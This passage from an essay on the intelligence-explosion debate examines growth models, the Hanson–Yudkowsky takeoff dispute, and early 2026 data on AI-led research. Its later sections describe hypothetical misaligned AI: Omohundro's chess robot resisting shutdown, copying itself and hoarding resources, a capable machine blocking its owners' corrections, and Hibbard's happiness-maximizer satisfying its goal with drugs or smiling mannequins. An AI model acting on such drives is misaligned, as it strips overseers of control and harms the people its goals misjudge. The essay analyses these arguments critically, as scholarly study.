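|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 12.25 | 30 |
| 0.9 | 2.59 | 58 | 613 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 148 | 8,103 |
| 1.1 | 2.87 | 1,024 | 10 billion |
| 2 | infinite | – | – |

If *a* is below 1, growth continues but its percentage rate keeps falling. If *a* is exactly 1, growth is exponential, like compound interest. Above 1, the percentage rate keeps rising and the solution reaches infinity in a finite time, at year 10 for *a* = 2 and year 100 for *a* = 1.1. Physical limits would prevent this, so the equation must stop applying before that date.

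In Yudkowsky's example, the exponent *a* is 2. One factor of *I* is the ordinary exponential growth of Moore's law, and the other arises because the designers speed up along with the chips. Good's argument doesn't imply a particular exponent. It supports an *a* greater than zero, because better designers presumably design faster, but an explosion in Yudkowsky's sense needs *a* to stay above 1 for a long time. The singularitarians assumed that it would, which is the claim in dispute.

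The table also shows why early evidence can't settle the matter. After ten years the curves for 0.9 and 1.1 differ by about a tenth, which ordinary measurement error could easily hide. By year 90 they differ by a factor of more than ten million.

There is also no agreed scale for *I*. A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy illustrates this with chess, which has a natural measure of strength, the Elo rating. A player with a 100-point lead wins about 64 per cent of the time. Computers' ratings rose in a nearly straight line for more than thirty years, although computing power and the efficiency of the algorithms both grew exponentially. This is a good reason not to infer intelligence from processor speeds, which was Hanson's first point. But the programs still surpassed every human player. They also did not design their successors, so the example provides little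 evidence about what a feedback loop would do.

Yudkowsky had seen the problem by 1998, when he answered an objection from Max More. More did not doubt that someone would eventually build human-level AI, but he saw no reason to expect a sudden jump from there to something drastically superior. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) called this the best objection he had received and replied with a model relating an AI's power, efficiency and intelligence. *Power* is the AI's hardware, and *efficiency* is how much intelligence it gets out of a given amount of power. A more intelligent AI can improve its own code, which makes it more efficient and therefore more intelligent still. Whether this continues depends on how steeply efficiency rises with intelligence. If the slope is too flat, the improvements die out and the AI gets stuck, like the chain reaction with an average below 1 in his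 later comparison.

He then gave an argument for More's side, that all humans have roughly the same level of intelligence, so minds in general might get stuck there. He replied that people have never tried to redesign their brains, so the human level is evidence about evolution and not about self-improvement. He expected an AI to get stuck earlier, when it could tune its own code but not understand how the whole program fitted together. Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO had stalled at about that point in the 1980s. He guessed that an AI that got past it would "snap" upwards past the human level. An AI that could program as well as a person would also have a computer's speed and accuracy, as if Garry Kasparov could blink and have Deep Blue check a million positions for him.

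This is a better argument than the one about Moore's law because it gives a reason for the slope to be steep at a particular point, but it is still a guess about a machine nobody had built. Yudkowsky acknowledged this, and wrote more than once in the same essay that More could be right. Fifteen years later, in a technical report, Yudkowsky still called "returns on cognitive reinvestment" the key issue and agreed with Anders Sandberg that hardly anyone had tried to formalize Good's thesis.

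### Good ideas get harder to find

The philosopher David Thorstad has made the most thorough case for a low exponent, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, and asks only why anyone should expect such extreme growth afterwards. Even exponential growth is often too slow for an explosion. At 2 per cent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. In Bostrom's later model of a takeoff, it grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

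Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the first fish are easy to catch and the ones that remain are deeper and warier. In the 1950s American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research, and by the 2000s they approved fewer than one. The productivity of semiconductor research also fell, by a factor of eighteen between 1971 and 2014, and the doublings of Moore's law continued only because companies put more people and money into the work.

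On these figures, the explosion in Yudkowsky's example would be slower but would still happen. An eighteenfold fall over 43 years, or about 21 doublings, means that each doubling took roughly 14 per cent more research than the one before. In his example each doubling also makes the researchers twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes about 0.57 times as much calendar time as the one before, instead of 0.5, and the series sums to about 4.7 years instead of four. In the equation, *a* falls from 2 to about 1.8.

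Diminishing returns therefore do not refute the speed explosion if the rest of the example is sound. They would matter much more if doubling chip speed produced much less than twice as much research. There is good reason to expect this, because researchers also need factories, materials and experimental results. Thorstad argues more generally that anyone who predicts sustained growth over many orders of magnitude needs strong evidence for it, and that a calculation that takes its main assumption from Moore's law does not provide it.

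### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil argued that any evolutionary process, biological or technological, speeds up because it uses its earlier products to make the next ones. He called this the law of accelerating returns. His argument does not require a machine that redesigns itself. In his account, Moore's law was only the latest phase of this acceleration. Computing had already moved from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, and each technology had taken over as its predecessor reached its limits.

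He gave the law a mathematical form. Suppose the power of computers, *V*, is proportional to the world's knowledge of how to build them, *W*, and that this knowledge grows in proportion to the computing that people apply to the task. If the amount of equipment stays constant, then d*W*/d*t* is proportional to *W*, and knowledge grows exponentially, which is the case *a* = 1. Kurzweil added that the resources people spend on computing, *N*, also grow exponentially. The rate of growth then rises too, and knowledge follows a double exponential:

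*W* = *W*<sub>0</sub> exp(*c*e<sup>*bt*</sup>),

where *b* is the rate at which resources grow and *c* collects the other constants. For example, if knowledge starts out growing at 10 per cent a year and resources grow at 5 per cent, knowledge reaches 3.7 times its original level after ten years, compared with 2.7 if resources stay fixed.

A double exponential gets very steep but never reaches infinity at a finite date, so Kurzweil's Singularity is not a singularity in the mathematical sense. He got his date by projecting when cheap computers would match and then vastly exceed the brain, whose capacity he put at about 10<sup>16</sup> calculations a second. The exponent of 1 is also an assumption here, since he took power to be proportional to knowledge. The growth of *N* cannot last indefinitely, because spending on computers cannot outgrow the economy.

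The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Singularity Is Far* that he shared Kurzweil's ethical sense but not his technological optimism. Chalmers objected to the step from hardware to minds because he thought software was the biggest bottleneck. No one had come close to finding the right algorithms, and he said in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades.

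Kurzweil put dates on many of his predictions, so they can be checked. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, twice organised volunteers to grade the ones in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He broke the chapters about 2009 and 2019 into 172 and 105 separate statements respectively, and the volunteers marked each on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. Their verdicts for 2009 split about evenly between right and wrong. For 2019 they marked more than half of the statements plainly false. Kurzweil himself had judged in 2010 that 86 per cent of his predictions for 2009 were correct or essentially correct.

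A score near half is good for detailed statements made ten years ahead, many of which would have sounded unlikely in 1999. The fall over the second decade is to be expected if errors build up. It also suggests that the law is a poor guide to daily life even where it holds for hardware. Kurzweil expected keyboards to be rare by 2019, but they stayed common for reasons that had little to do with the price of computing. His best-known forecast is still open. He has a $20,000 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that, before the end of 2029, a machine will pass the Turing test by passing for human in long typed conversations.

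### Curves that level off

Theodore Modis, a physicist turned forecaster, objected that nothing in nature grows exponentially for ever. Apparent exponentials are usually the first part of an S-curve, which rises steeply and then flattens near a limit. Thorstad gives the example of world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted a curve to the population data that reached infinity in 2026. It is now 2026, and the population is a little over 8 billion. The United Nations has projected that it will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

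Kurzweil answered that each technology follows an S-curve, but a new one begins as the old one flattens, so overall performance keeps rising. The history of computing up to 2005 fits this pattern, but that doesn't guarantee that a successor will always arrive on time, and a longer chain of technologies requires more luck.

Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at an American naval research centre, thought that the slowdown had already begun. In 2005 he published a count of important innovations, taken from a reference work on the history of science and technology, and divided the number in each period by the world's population. By this measure the rate of innovation peaked in 1873 and had fallen since. Kurzweil and others replied that the list was arbitrary. An editor decides what counts as one innovation, and might give one entry to the telephone and one to forty years of work on software. Dividing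 by population also explains much of the decline, because the population grew several times over after 1873, so innovations per head could fall even while the total rose. Still, a fall per head is what one would expect from Thorstad's fishing pond analogy, and it is a difficulty for the view that all technology is accelerating.

Nick Szabo, a computer scientist known for his work on digital contracts, argued from physics that all exponential growth in computing must eventually slow. Any computer needs matter, and the amount within reach can grow no faster than a sphere expanding at the speed of light, so no faster than the cube of the time elapsed. Such growth corresponds to an exponent of two thirds in the equation. Szabo concluded that what people called the Singularity would at most be a period of fast growth.

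He was right that the curve would eventually bend, but most singularitarians had never relied on infinite growth. One of Szabo's readers replied that the physicist Seth Lloyd had calculated the ultimate limits on computation, and that these are so high that they hardly matter. Even if Lloyd were wrong by many orders of magnitude, computers would still have many doublings to go. Chalmers also accepted that physics imposes limits but thought they hardly mattered, since human brains seem unlikely to be anywhere near them. A limit a million times above us would leave room for everything that Good predicted, and the laws of physics give no reason to expect a limit only slightly above us, which would rule it out.

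Szabo had another objection, which deserved more attention than it got. He had worked with programs that improve designs by trial and selection, as evolution does, and had found that their simulated environment limits how much they can learn. They worked well for electronic circuits, which are easy to simulate, but badly for most other things. Attempts to make such a program evolve a better version of itself failed for a related reason. Each new version had to be run in full to find out whether it was better.

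### Kelly's "thinkism"

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, extended this kind of objection to the whole of science. In late 2008 he coined the word "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He argued that nobody can work out how a cell ages by reading everything biologists have published and thinking hard about it, because much of the necessary information isn't there. Someone has to do the experiments, which can't go faster than the cells metabolise. Physicists a thousand times cleverer than ours would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Computer simulations help, but people have to test them against real cells and atoms, which takes time. Kelly accepted that a machine smarter than us was probably possible and would speed up discovery, but he denied that the results would arrive within days or even years.

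A hypothetical ten-year research project illustrates the objection. If six years are spent thinking and four waiting for experiments, a machine that did the thinking instantly would still take four years to finish, so no machine, however fast at thinking, could make the project more than two and a half times faster.

Anissimov, in *Think Twice*, replied that the four years are not fixed. An AI might run each experiment faster, learn more from it, run many at once, and choose better ones. Laboratory robots could already perform 1,536 chemical tests at the same time, using 23 billionths of a litre of each compound. A better scientist might learn from ten experiments what a worse one would learn from a thousand. Anissimov also argued that people are slow to use what they already have. The Romans had everything they needed for a hot-air balloon but never made one, and centuries passed between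 the spread of lenses and the discovery of cells. As evidence that a good mind needs little data, he cited a study in which half of the participants recognised Napoleon in a picture of six by seven pixels.

The last example is weaker than it looks, because people recognise Napoleon from 42 pixels only after seeing him many times before, and a scientist at the edge of knowledge has no such memory. Running experiments in parallel also doesn't speed up a single slow one. If doctors want to know whether a treatment adds ten years to people's lives, a thousand simultaneous trials will take about as long as one. Anissimov's best evidence was the Second World War, when radar, jet aircraft, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers all appeared or matured within about six years. He guessed that innovation had gone three or four times faster than before the war. That shows that the pace of research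 isn't fixed, but a fourfold increase is far short of an intelligence explosion.

Kelly was largely right about ageing and particle physics in the short run, but in both fields physical processes limit the speed of research. The intelligence explosion was supposed to begin with research on AI, where most experiments are programs that run on computers and don't have to wait for cells to divide. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), both then at the Singularity Institute, based their later version of the argument on advantages of this kind and did not assume that Moore's law would continue. Software can move to more or faster hardware, and once someone has trained one capable AI, they can copy it to make a second. If Kelly's objection to thinkism applies here, it is because the supply of computers limits research, since researchers must run a new idea at some scale to learn whether it works. Szabo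 had met the same difficulty with his evolving programs.

### AI research by AI

The argument is now about software more than chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion*, a report from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, examines whether the returns to software research are greater or less than one. Suppose that every doubling of the total research done so far doubles the quality of AI software *r* times, and that the software does the research. This gives the earlier equation with *a* = 2 − 1/*r*. If *r* is 2, the exponent is 1.5 and growth is faster than exponential. If *r* is 1, the exponent is 1 and growth is exponential. If *r* is a half, the exponent is zero, and the feedback only just offsets the increasing difficulty of the work. The report also considers whether researchers need fast-growing computing power to discover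 better algorithms, which is the form of Kelly's objection that matters most for AI.

Some direct evidence has begun to appear. In September 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a measure of how much of its own AI research and development Claude "leads". The share rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings. The company did not find a sustained doubling in the speed of its research.

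These results are consistent. If Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. Claude would have to do half the work instantly to double the pace, and nine tenths to multiply it by ten. The rise from February to August was very steep, and a few more years of similar growth would create the conditions the singularitarians were arguing about. But a faster laboratory might not lead to an explosion, because the next improvement might be harder by enough to cancel the gain in speed. Estimating the exponent would require measuring the pace of progress over several generations of models that had each done most of the work on the next. Six months of figures from one company are not enough to distinguish an exponent of 0.9 from one of 1.1.

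## Would one AI project pull ahead of the whole world?

If AI research did speed itself up, one laboratory might keep the gains, or they might spread through the whole economy. Yudkowsky expected one project to win and wanted the Singularity Institute to be ready for it. Hanson thought a single winner very unlikely, and they debated the question on Overcoming Bias in 2008. Both expected machines to transform the world, but they disagreed about takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Yudkowsky thought it would be sudden and confined to one place, which became known as "foom".

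In the posts that he and Yudkowsky later collected, Hanson began with an imaginary business plan for a company called UberTool. The company has found a set of tools that each help improve the others. It plans to improve them in private until its costs are low enough for it to take over most of the world's industries. Hanson asked his readers what would persuade them to invest.

Hanson thought the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying this. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. He foresaw what the tools would look like long before most of his profession. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team dispersed. Hanson concluded that a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones usually come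 from a big community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky was astonished that anyone would compare a computer mouse to a self-improving AI, since a mouse can't design a better mouse. He wrote that if each click had raised the IQ of Douglas Engelbart, the mouse's inventor, by a point, the outcome might have been different.

### Yudkowsky's case for a sudden jump

Yudkowsky described intelligence as the ability to hit a small target in a large space of possibilities. Randomly rearranging the parts of a car, for example, would almost never produce something that could travel. Natural selection and human engineers can both find designs that work, but selection takes millions of years to produce a complex new one, while a programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. In both cases the designer stays much the same while the designs improve. Evolution produced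 cats without much changing how evolution works, and scientists build on one another's discoveries with the same kind of brain as the first farmers. An AI that understood its own code could also improve itself as a designer.

He gave several reasons why such a process might move in jumps.

- In a *cascade*, one improvement opens the way to another. Farming led to regular trade, trade to records of debt, and those records to writing.
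- A *cycle* is a cascade that feeds its output back into its input in a regular way. Yudkowsky again used the example of a nuclear chain reaction. In the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942, each fission caused an average of only 1.0006 more, yet the intensity doubled every two minutes.
- An *insight* makes a whole class of problems cheaper to solve, as Newton's calculus did. A team with an insight into intelligence could leap ahead of its rivals, and an AI could do so when it became able to work on the theory of AI itself.
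- *Recursion* means that the improvement applies to whatever is doing the improving.

Yudkowsky did not think recursion alone was enough for runaway improvement. He imagined a compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code and makes them faster. If it made itself 20 per cent faster and used the time saved to look for further gains, its total gain would rise from 20 to 24 to 24.8 per cent and never pass 25. Lenat's EURISKO was more recursive, since it could revise the rules by which it revised its rules, but Yudkowsky thought it had stalled for lack of insight. He added a last item, "magic", for the shortcuts that a smarter mind would find and he could not foresee.

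His main evidence came from human evolution. People and chimpanzees share about 95 per cent of their DNA, and their lines separated only a few million years ago. Natural selection had acted on the human line with roughly constant force, and he saw no sign that each further gain in intelligence had taken exponentially longer. Yet only people build cities. To mock Hanson's reasoning, he wrote a dialogue set before human history, in which a sceptic insists that hominids can't pull away because chimpanzees will be 95 per cent as good at trading ideas.

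Hanson replied that the hominids pulled away because species cannot copy one another's genes. An improvement to the human brain could spread only through the descendants of those who had it. People can copy one another's inventions, so the first farmers and the first industrialists gained much smaller leads. Yudkowsky answered that a person couldn't install an AI's improved mental machinery. Hanson asked why other AIs couldn't. Yudkowsky expected rival AIs to have designs too different for them to exchange much, and added that if they did trade improvements, all of them together might still leave people behind.

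The comparison with chimpanzees is good evidence that a modest change in a brain can have enormous effects, but weaker evidence for a takeover in days. Most of the visible difference between the two species appeared in the last ten thousand years, while human brains hardly changed. Accumulated knowledge must therefore have produced much of that difference, and knowledge takes many people to accumulate.

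Yudkowsky's argument for extreme speed depended partly on computers running faster than brains. At ten thousand times human speed, a team would get through nearly a year of research in fifty minutes. If it found a way to think 50 per cent faster and kept this from its rivals for fifty minutes, it would gain an extra half-year of research, in which it might find another improvement. The team would also need to make its own equipment. He argued that a modern computer sent back to 1950 could not have taken over the world, because making more computers requires a chain of factories, but that a nanotechnological factory that could copy itself might be able to. Hanson thought futurists habitually underestimated how much any producer depends on the rest of the world.

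### How Hanson got a doubling time of weeks

Hanson preferred to reason from concepts that economists had already tested on other cases, and he was particularly interested in the few occasions when growth had sped up. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000), he fitted a model to 54 estimates of world output over two million years. The oldest are estimates of population, since output per person hardly changed while nearly everyone lived at subsistence level. Three periods of steady exponential growth, which he called the hunting, farming and industry modes, fitted the figures well. For comparison, he added the earlier growth of the largest animal brains.

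| What grew | Doubling time | How many times faster than the mode before | 6.3 years divided by that number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | – | – |
| Hunting economy | 224,000 years | 152 | 2.2 weeks |
| Farming economy | 909 years | 246 | 1.3 weeks |
| Industrial economy | 6.3 years | 144 | 2.3 weeks |

The last column is his forecast. If the next mode is as much faster than industry as farming was than hunting, its doubling time will be 6.3 years, or about 329 weeks, divided by 246. That gives 1.3 weeks. (Hanson's own figure in the first row is 2.1 weeks. The small difference probably comes from rounding.)

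World output was in fact doubling about every fifteen years when he wrote. He got 6.3 years by treating the economy as a mixture of an old sector, *x*, and a new one, *y*, with total output

(*x*<sup>*a*</sup> + *y*<sup>*a*</sup>)<sup>1/*a*</sup>.

When this *a* (unrelated to the exponent in the growth equation for AI) is 1, the formula adds the two sectors. When it is large, the total stays close to whichever sector is bigger, so growth changes abruptly as the new sector overtakes the old one. When it is near zero, the change is very gradual. Hanson's best fit was 2.4 for the arrival of farming and 0.094 for industry. The low value for industry meant that the industrial revolution was still under way. In *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* (2004) he wrote that the economy was slowly approaching its "real" doubling time of about six years.

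The decimals make the result look much more precise than it is. It rests on three ratios, one of which compares an economy with the size of animals' brains. Hanson first announced the idea to a mailing list in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), where he put the next doubling time between one month and four years. A simpler version of the later model, which just added the modes together, gave anything from under three weeks to four years. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, written for IEEE Spectrum in 2008, his range was "a week to a month". He started there from a doubling time of fifteen years and a speed-up of between 60 and 250 times, but those numbers give three weeks to three months. Getting close to his range requires starting from the six-year figure.

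Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell observes in *a note on historical economic growth* that the record could reflect a continuous acceleration rather than separate modes. There would then be no reason to expect another jump of about the same size. Hanson had tried a single accelerating curve, but its average error was 10 per cent, compared with 1.7 per cent for his three modes.

His model had the industrial sector overtaking the old economy in 2020, but growth has not sped up as it predicted. World output has recently grown by about 3 per cent a year, a rate that doubles it in about 23 years. The model's failure changes the forecast less than one might think, because dividing 23 years by the same ratios still gives a doubling time of between five and nine weeks. The forecast depends far more on whether a third jump comes at all, and Hanson thought it would probably come within a century.

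### Copied brains and many winners

Hanson then asked what could make a whole economy grow so much faster. Only something that replaced human labour in general would be enough, because about two thirds of income in rich countries went directly to wages. Improving one industry would not be enough. Even Drexler's machines would have a limited effect, since manufacturing made up less than a tenth of American output.

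He expected uploads to do this before anyone designed an artificial mind, because engineers could copy a brain without understanding how it thinks. He thought the computers and brain scans would be ready in a few decades, though accurate models of every type of neuron part might take longer. The first copy might cost billions of dollars, but the millionth perhaps only thousands. Even if uploads were no cleverer than the people they came from, growth would speed up because firms could make trained workers as fast as they needed them, computers would keep getting cheaper, and people would improve computers faster as they used them more.

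In the debate he suggested that dozens of groups would try to create uploads once a project with a 1 per cent chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. Most would fail within a decade. News of a success would attract enormous investment to the others, so he didn't expect the leader to be much more than a year ahead. The leader would then have to make its uploads cheaper, through a few important discoveries and thousands of minor ones, and deal with suppliers, customers and regulators, and another firm might be better at this. The winner could make trillions of dollars without being able to rule the world.

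Hanson listed conditions that would make one competitor's lead larger or smaller. Leads grow when quality depends on a few crucial choices and when earlier wins make later ones easier. They shrink when firms learn one another's secrets, share standards or buy parts from each other. This list was probably his most useful contribution, because people can look for each condition in a real industry.

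Carl Shulman, who wrote guest posts for the debate, thought uploads would be ideal conspirators. A government could scan a few loyal experts, run millions of copies, and restore them from saved versions if their loyalties began to drift. Hanson told him this sounded paranoid. He pointed out that twins fight and that people who share an ideology split into factions. He also worried that talk of a total war for technology could bring one about, because a group that expects such a war will refuse to share anything.

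Shulman's worry deserved a better answer, given Hanson's own growth figures. In an economy that doubles every two weeks, a group three months ahead would be about ninety times larger than its nearest rival, if it could grow that fast alone and keep its methods secret. Hanson's year-long lead comes earlier, when uploads are still too expensive to speed anything up, but he still had to explain why the gap would not matter later. He argued that groups cannot grow that fast alone because they need one another's parts and ideas. So his case depended much more on trade and leaks than on a slow takeoff.

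### A few deep insights, or a great deal of knowledge?

Much of the disagreement was about what intelligence depends on. If it depends on a few deep insights, a small team might find them first and get far ahead of everyone else. But no team could get very far ahead if intelligence depends on a vast stock of knowledge, because collecting it takes time and money and others can collect it too.

Their example was Cyc, the project that Lenat started after EURISKO. By 2008, his staff had spent more than twenty years typing millions of common-sense facts into a computer. Lenat had concluded that programs learned slowly because they knew so little, and that researchers paid too much attention to architecture. Hanson found this plausible, and expected that anyone making a serious attempt at AI would want to import Cyc's knowledge, whatever the design of their own system.

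Yudkowsky thought that Cyc had almost no knowledge to import. He suggested replacing every English word in a program with a meaningless symbol to see what the program could still do. The chess program Deep Blue would play just as well, but Cyc would be left with rows of symbols unconnected to the world. He wrote that nobody can explain to a chimpanzee that Paris is the capital of France, even though a chimpanzee's brain is far more sophisticated than Cyc. He thought the machinery for learning had to come first. Hanson replied that computers already did many things that nobody could train a chimpanzee to do, and that answering questions from an encyclopedia might be a sensible place to start.

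In 2010 Hanson compared a mind to New York City. The land around the city was worth trillions of dollars because of how people had organised themselves there, yet no one had a good theory of why this worked so well. He thought no genius could derive a perfect city from first principles and use the profits to conquer the world. Cities improve through many adjustments to parts that depend on each other, and he expected minds to improve the same way. But the analogy can't rule out a simple method of learning, and the AI systems of the 2020s used a fairly simple one.

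### What happened instead

Large language models learn by predicting the next fragment of text, using a design that Google researchers published in 2017. One model can translate, write programs and discuss medicine, although nobody built a separate module for each task. Such models are much closer to Yudkowsky's general learner than to Lenat's database, Cyc, and the leading developers did not build on Cyc.

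But the models need a huge amount of content. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion fragments of text. Lenat was right that a machine needs a lot of knowledge, but wrong that people would have to enter it by hand. Yudkowsky's test with meaningless symbols also looks less decisive now, because a language model receives every fragment as an arbitrary number and still acquires a great deal of usable knowledge from the patterns among them.

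The cost of training has kept small teams out of the lead. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that GPT-4, released in 2023, had cost more than $100 million to train. Only a few companies can pay for the largest models, and most of them buy their chips from one designer, Nvidia. The industry is very concentrated, but no developer has kept a long lead. OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well on many tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek also described its method and let anyone download the model. Researchers change employers, publish papers and study their rivals' products, much as Hanson's list would suggest. Unlike UberTool, the companies also sell access to their models.

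Hanson was wrong about uploads, which nobody has made. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has some 86 billion, and making a working copy of one would take more than a wiring diagram.

The close race so far favours Hanson, but only to a limited extent, because Yudkowsky expected the leader to pull away once AI did most of the work of improving AI. At Anthropic, people still supervised that work in the summer of 2026. A rival four months behind can still compete when a new generation of models takes many months to build, but it might not be able to if a generation took a week. The outcome would then depend on whether the rival could still copy the leader's methods and whether the leader still had to wait for chips.

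### What the two men made of it later

They debated again in person in June 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street, and neither gave up his position. When the ebook came out, an economist writing at Econlib (2013) sided with Hanson about what would happen if superintelligence arrived, but was surprised that Hanson found its arrival plausible. The economist thought observation was a better guide to the world than imagination.

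In 2017 Yudkowsky claimed AlphaGo Zero, a program from the London company DeepMind, as some support for his view. It learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying any human games, and within days it was stronger than the version that had beaten one of the world's best players. He took this as a sign that a simple architecture could outperform accumulated human knowledge. Hanson answered that success in one narrow game was weak evidence about systems that must do everything. Yudkowsky later acknowledged that he had also been wrong about how AI would advance. Deep learning, the method behind both AlphaGo Zero and the language models, had scaled up and generalised much earlier and faster than the view he had defended against Hanson implied. He took this as a reason to expect more such surprises.

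Hanson expanded his upload scenario into a book, *The Age of Em* (2016). In 2023, when language models were widely used, he still thought a single AI would suddenly outgrow everyone's control only if a series of unlikely assumptions held.

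## Why did they think superintelligence could be dangerous?

When Yudkowsky was in a hurry to have a superintelligence built, he believed that any superintelligence was bound to be good, in which case it would hardly matter which project built one first. He had given up this belief by 2003. The argument that replaced it is that a very capable machine will pursue whatever goal its makers actually gave it, which may not be the goal they intended, and that they may be unable to stop it.

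### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

In 1997 Yudkowsky thought he could prove that building a superintelligence was right. He reconstructed the proof, with some pain, in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. Suppose that life has a meaning with probability *p*, and that in that case building the machine is worth *A* and not building it is worth *B*. If life has no meaning, both choices are worth zero. The expected advantage of building is then

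*p*(*A* − *B*) + (1 − *p*)(0 − 0) = *p*(*A* − *B*).

The sign of the answer doesn't depend on *p*, so he felt free to ignore the possibility that life is meaningless. Philosophers had argued for 2,500 years about what the meaning of life was, so he left that question to the superintelligence. He argued that anyone who said the machine would wipe out humanity must think either that doing so was right or that nothing was right, in which case they had no grounds for objecting.

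The algebra is fine, but the answer to the objectors overlooks the obvious possibility that the machine could wipe out humanity even though doing so is wrong. Yudkowsky had thought that any mind that discovered what it should do would be bound to do it. But a machine could work out exactly what people mean by "right" and have no motivation to act on it.

He gave up his earlier view slowly. By 2001 he recommended a Friendly design as a precaution, though he still doubted that a superintelligence could spend its powers on something as pointless as paperclips. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), he says that he finally changed his mind while writing a science-fiction story. The story featured a mindless physical effect that forced a certain outcome and arranged earlier events to suit. He had been comparing human intelligence with natural selection, and this effect gave him a third case. All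 three restrict the future to a small part of what is possible, and he called anything that does this an optimisation process.

An optimiser needs a model that connects actions with outcomes, and a utility function, which is a rule for scoring the outcomes. With a different rule, the same optimiser will steer towards different outcomes. Yudkowsky re-examined his 1997 design and concluded that it would have turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run. He admits he is unsure of the order of these events and even of the years.

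A reader called Roko objected that not every mind is an optimiser of this kind, and that a machine with a fixed scoring rule may be easy to describe mathematically without being a good thing to build. Yudkowsky agreed that people don't work that way but stood by his insight. Roko's point limits the argument, because its later steps are most convincing for a machine that has a fixed score to maximise.

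### From a wrong goal to a disaster

The argument starts from the claim that a mind's intelligence does not determine its goals. An essay in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) bases this claim on the philosopher David Hume. If a mind prefers one thing to another, some step in its workings must rank them, and someone could build a nearly identical mind with the ranking reversed. So for every mind that thinks paperclips are a silly thing to pursue, there could be another that doesn't. This shows that bad goals are possible, but how likely they are depends on how people build the machines.

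In "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that even a robot built to play chess would resist being switched off, try to copy itself and gather resources even if this harmed other people, unless its designers took special care. Suppose the robot scores a point for each win and wins 60 per cent of its games. It can expect 60 points if its owner switches it off after 100 games, but 6,000 if it prevents this and plays 10,000. It would prefer the larger number even if it had no fear of death, and the same is true if the points are for paperclips or cures for cancer. Money and computing power would also help with most goals. The robot would also have a reason to keep its present goal, because it would win less chess if someone rewrote it to care about draughts.

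The example depends on a score with no upper limit and a robot that plans far ahead. A robot that cares only about today's game has little reason to resist being switched off tonight. Designers can therefore weaken these drives, but they may have to give up some of the long-range planning that would make the machine useful.

The last step in the argument is that a mistake in the goal becomes more dangerous as the machine becomes more capable. Owners can correct a weak machine when it does something they dislike. A machine that had become more capable than its owners, perhaps through the fast takeoff that Hanson doubted, would have a reason to stop them from correcting it. If the score it was maximizing left out something people value, it would sacrifice that thing whenever doing so raised the score.

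Even Ben Goertzel, the Singularity Institute's former director of research, was not persuaded that advanced AI would almost certainly lead to disaster. In "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea", he accepted that it carried risks but complained that he had skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject without finding a clear logical argument for the stronger claim, and had to put one together himself. The complaint was reasonable, because Omohundro's drives make a mistaken goal more dangerous but do not show how likely the mistake is. Yudkowsky relied mainly on examples to support that part of the argument.

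### Bill Hibbard's smiling people

His favourite example came from Bill Hibbard, a scientist in Madison, Wisconsin, who also thought that superintelligence was dangerous. In a 2001 article, Hibbard proposed giving machines an innate love of people. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build more intelligent machines with the hard-wired goal of increasing what the simple machines had learned to recognise as happiness.

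Yudkowsky and Hibbard argued about this on SL4 in May 2003. Yudkowsky wrote that such a machine could satisfy its goal by drugging people or by making quintillions of tiny mannequins with happy expressions. The design would seem to work as long as the machine was too weak to replace people. Hibbard answered that a baby first loves its mother for her warmth and milk, then comes to value much more about her as it learns. He loved to hear happiness in his wife's voice, and he had never thought of drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording. But Hibbard's human brain gave him many values besides the sound of her voice.

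In 2006 Yudkowsky discussed the proposal in a book chapter, this time asking whether the machine would fill the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) objected that Yudkowsky assumed a machine clever enough to control a galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human one. He called these assumptions contradictory and accused Yudkowsky of preferring drama to reason.

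Yudkowsky replied that a machine able to tell two things apart will not necessarily classify them as someone else would. Any computer can tell that two pictures differ, but nothing in the pictures determines which of them should count as a smile. He illustrated this in *Magical Categories* (2008) with a story that he warned might not be true. Researchers train a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks and 50 of empty forest. It then classifies another 100 correctly, but fails in the army's own tests. The network has learned to recognise the weather, because the researchers photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the forest on sunny ones.

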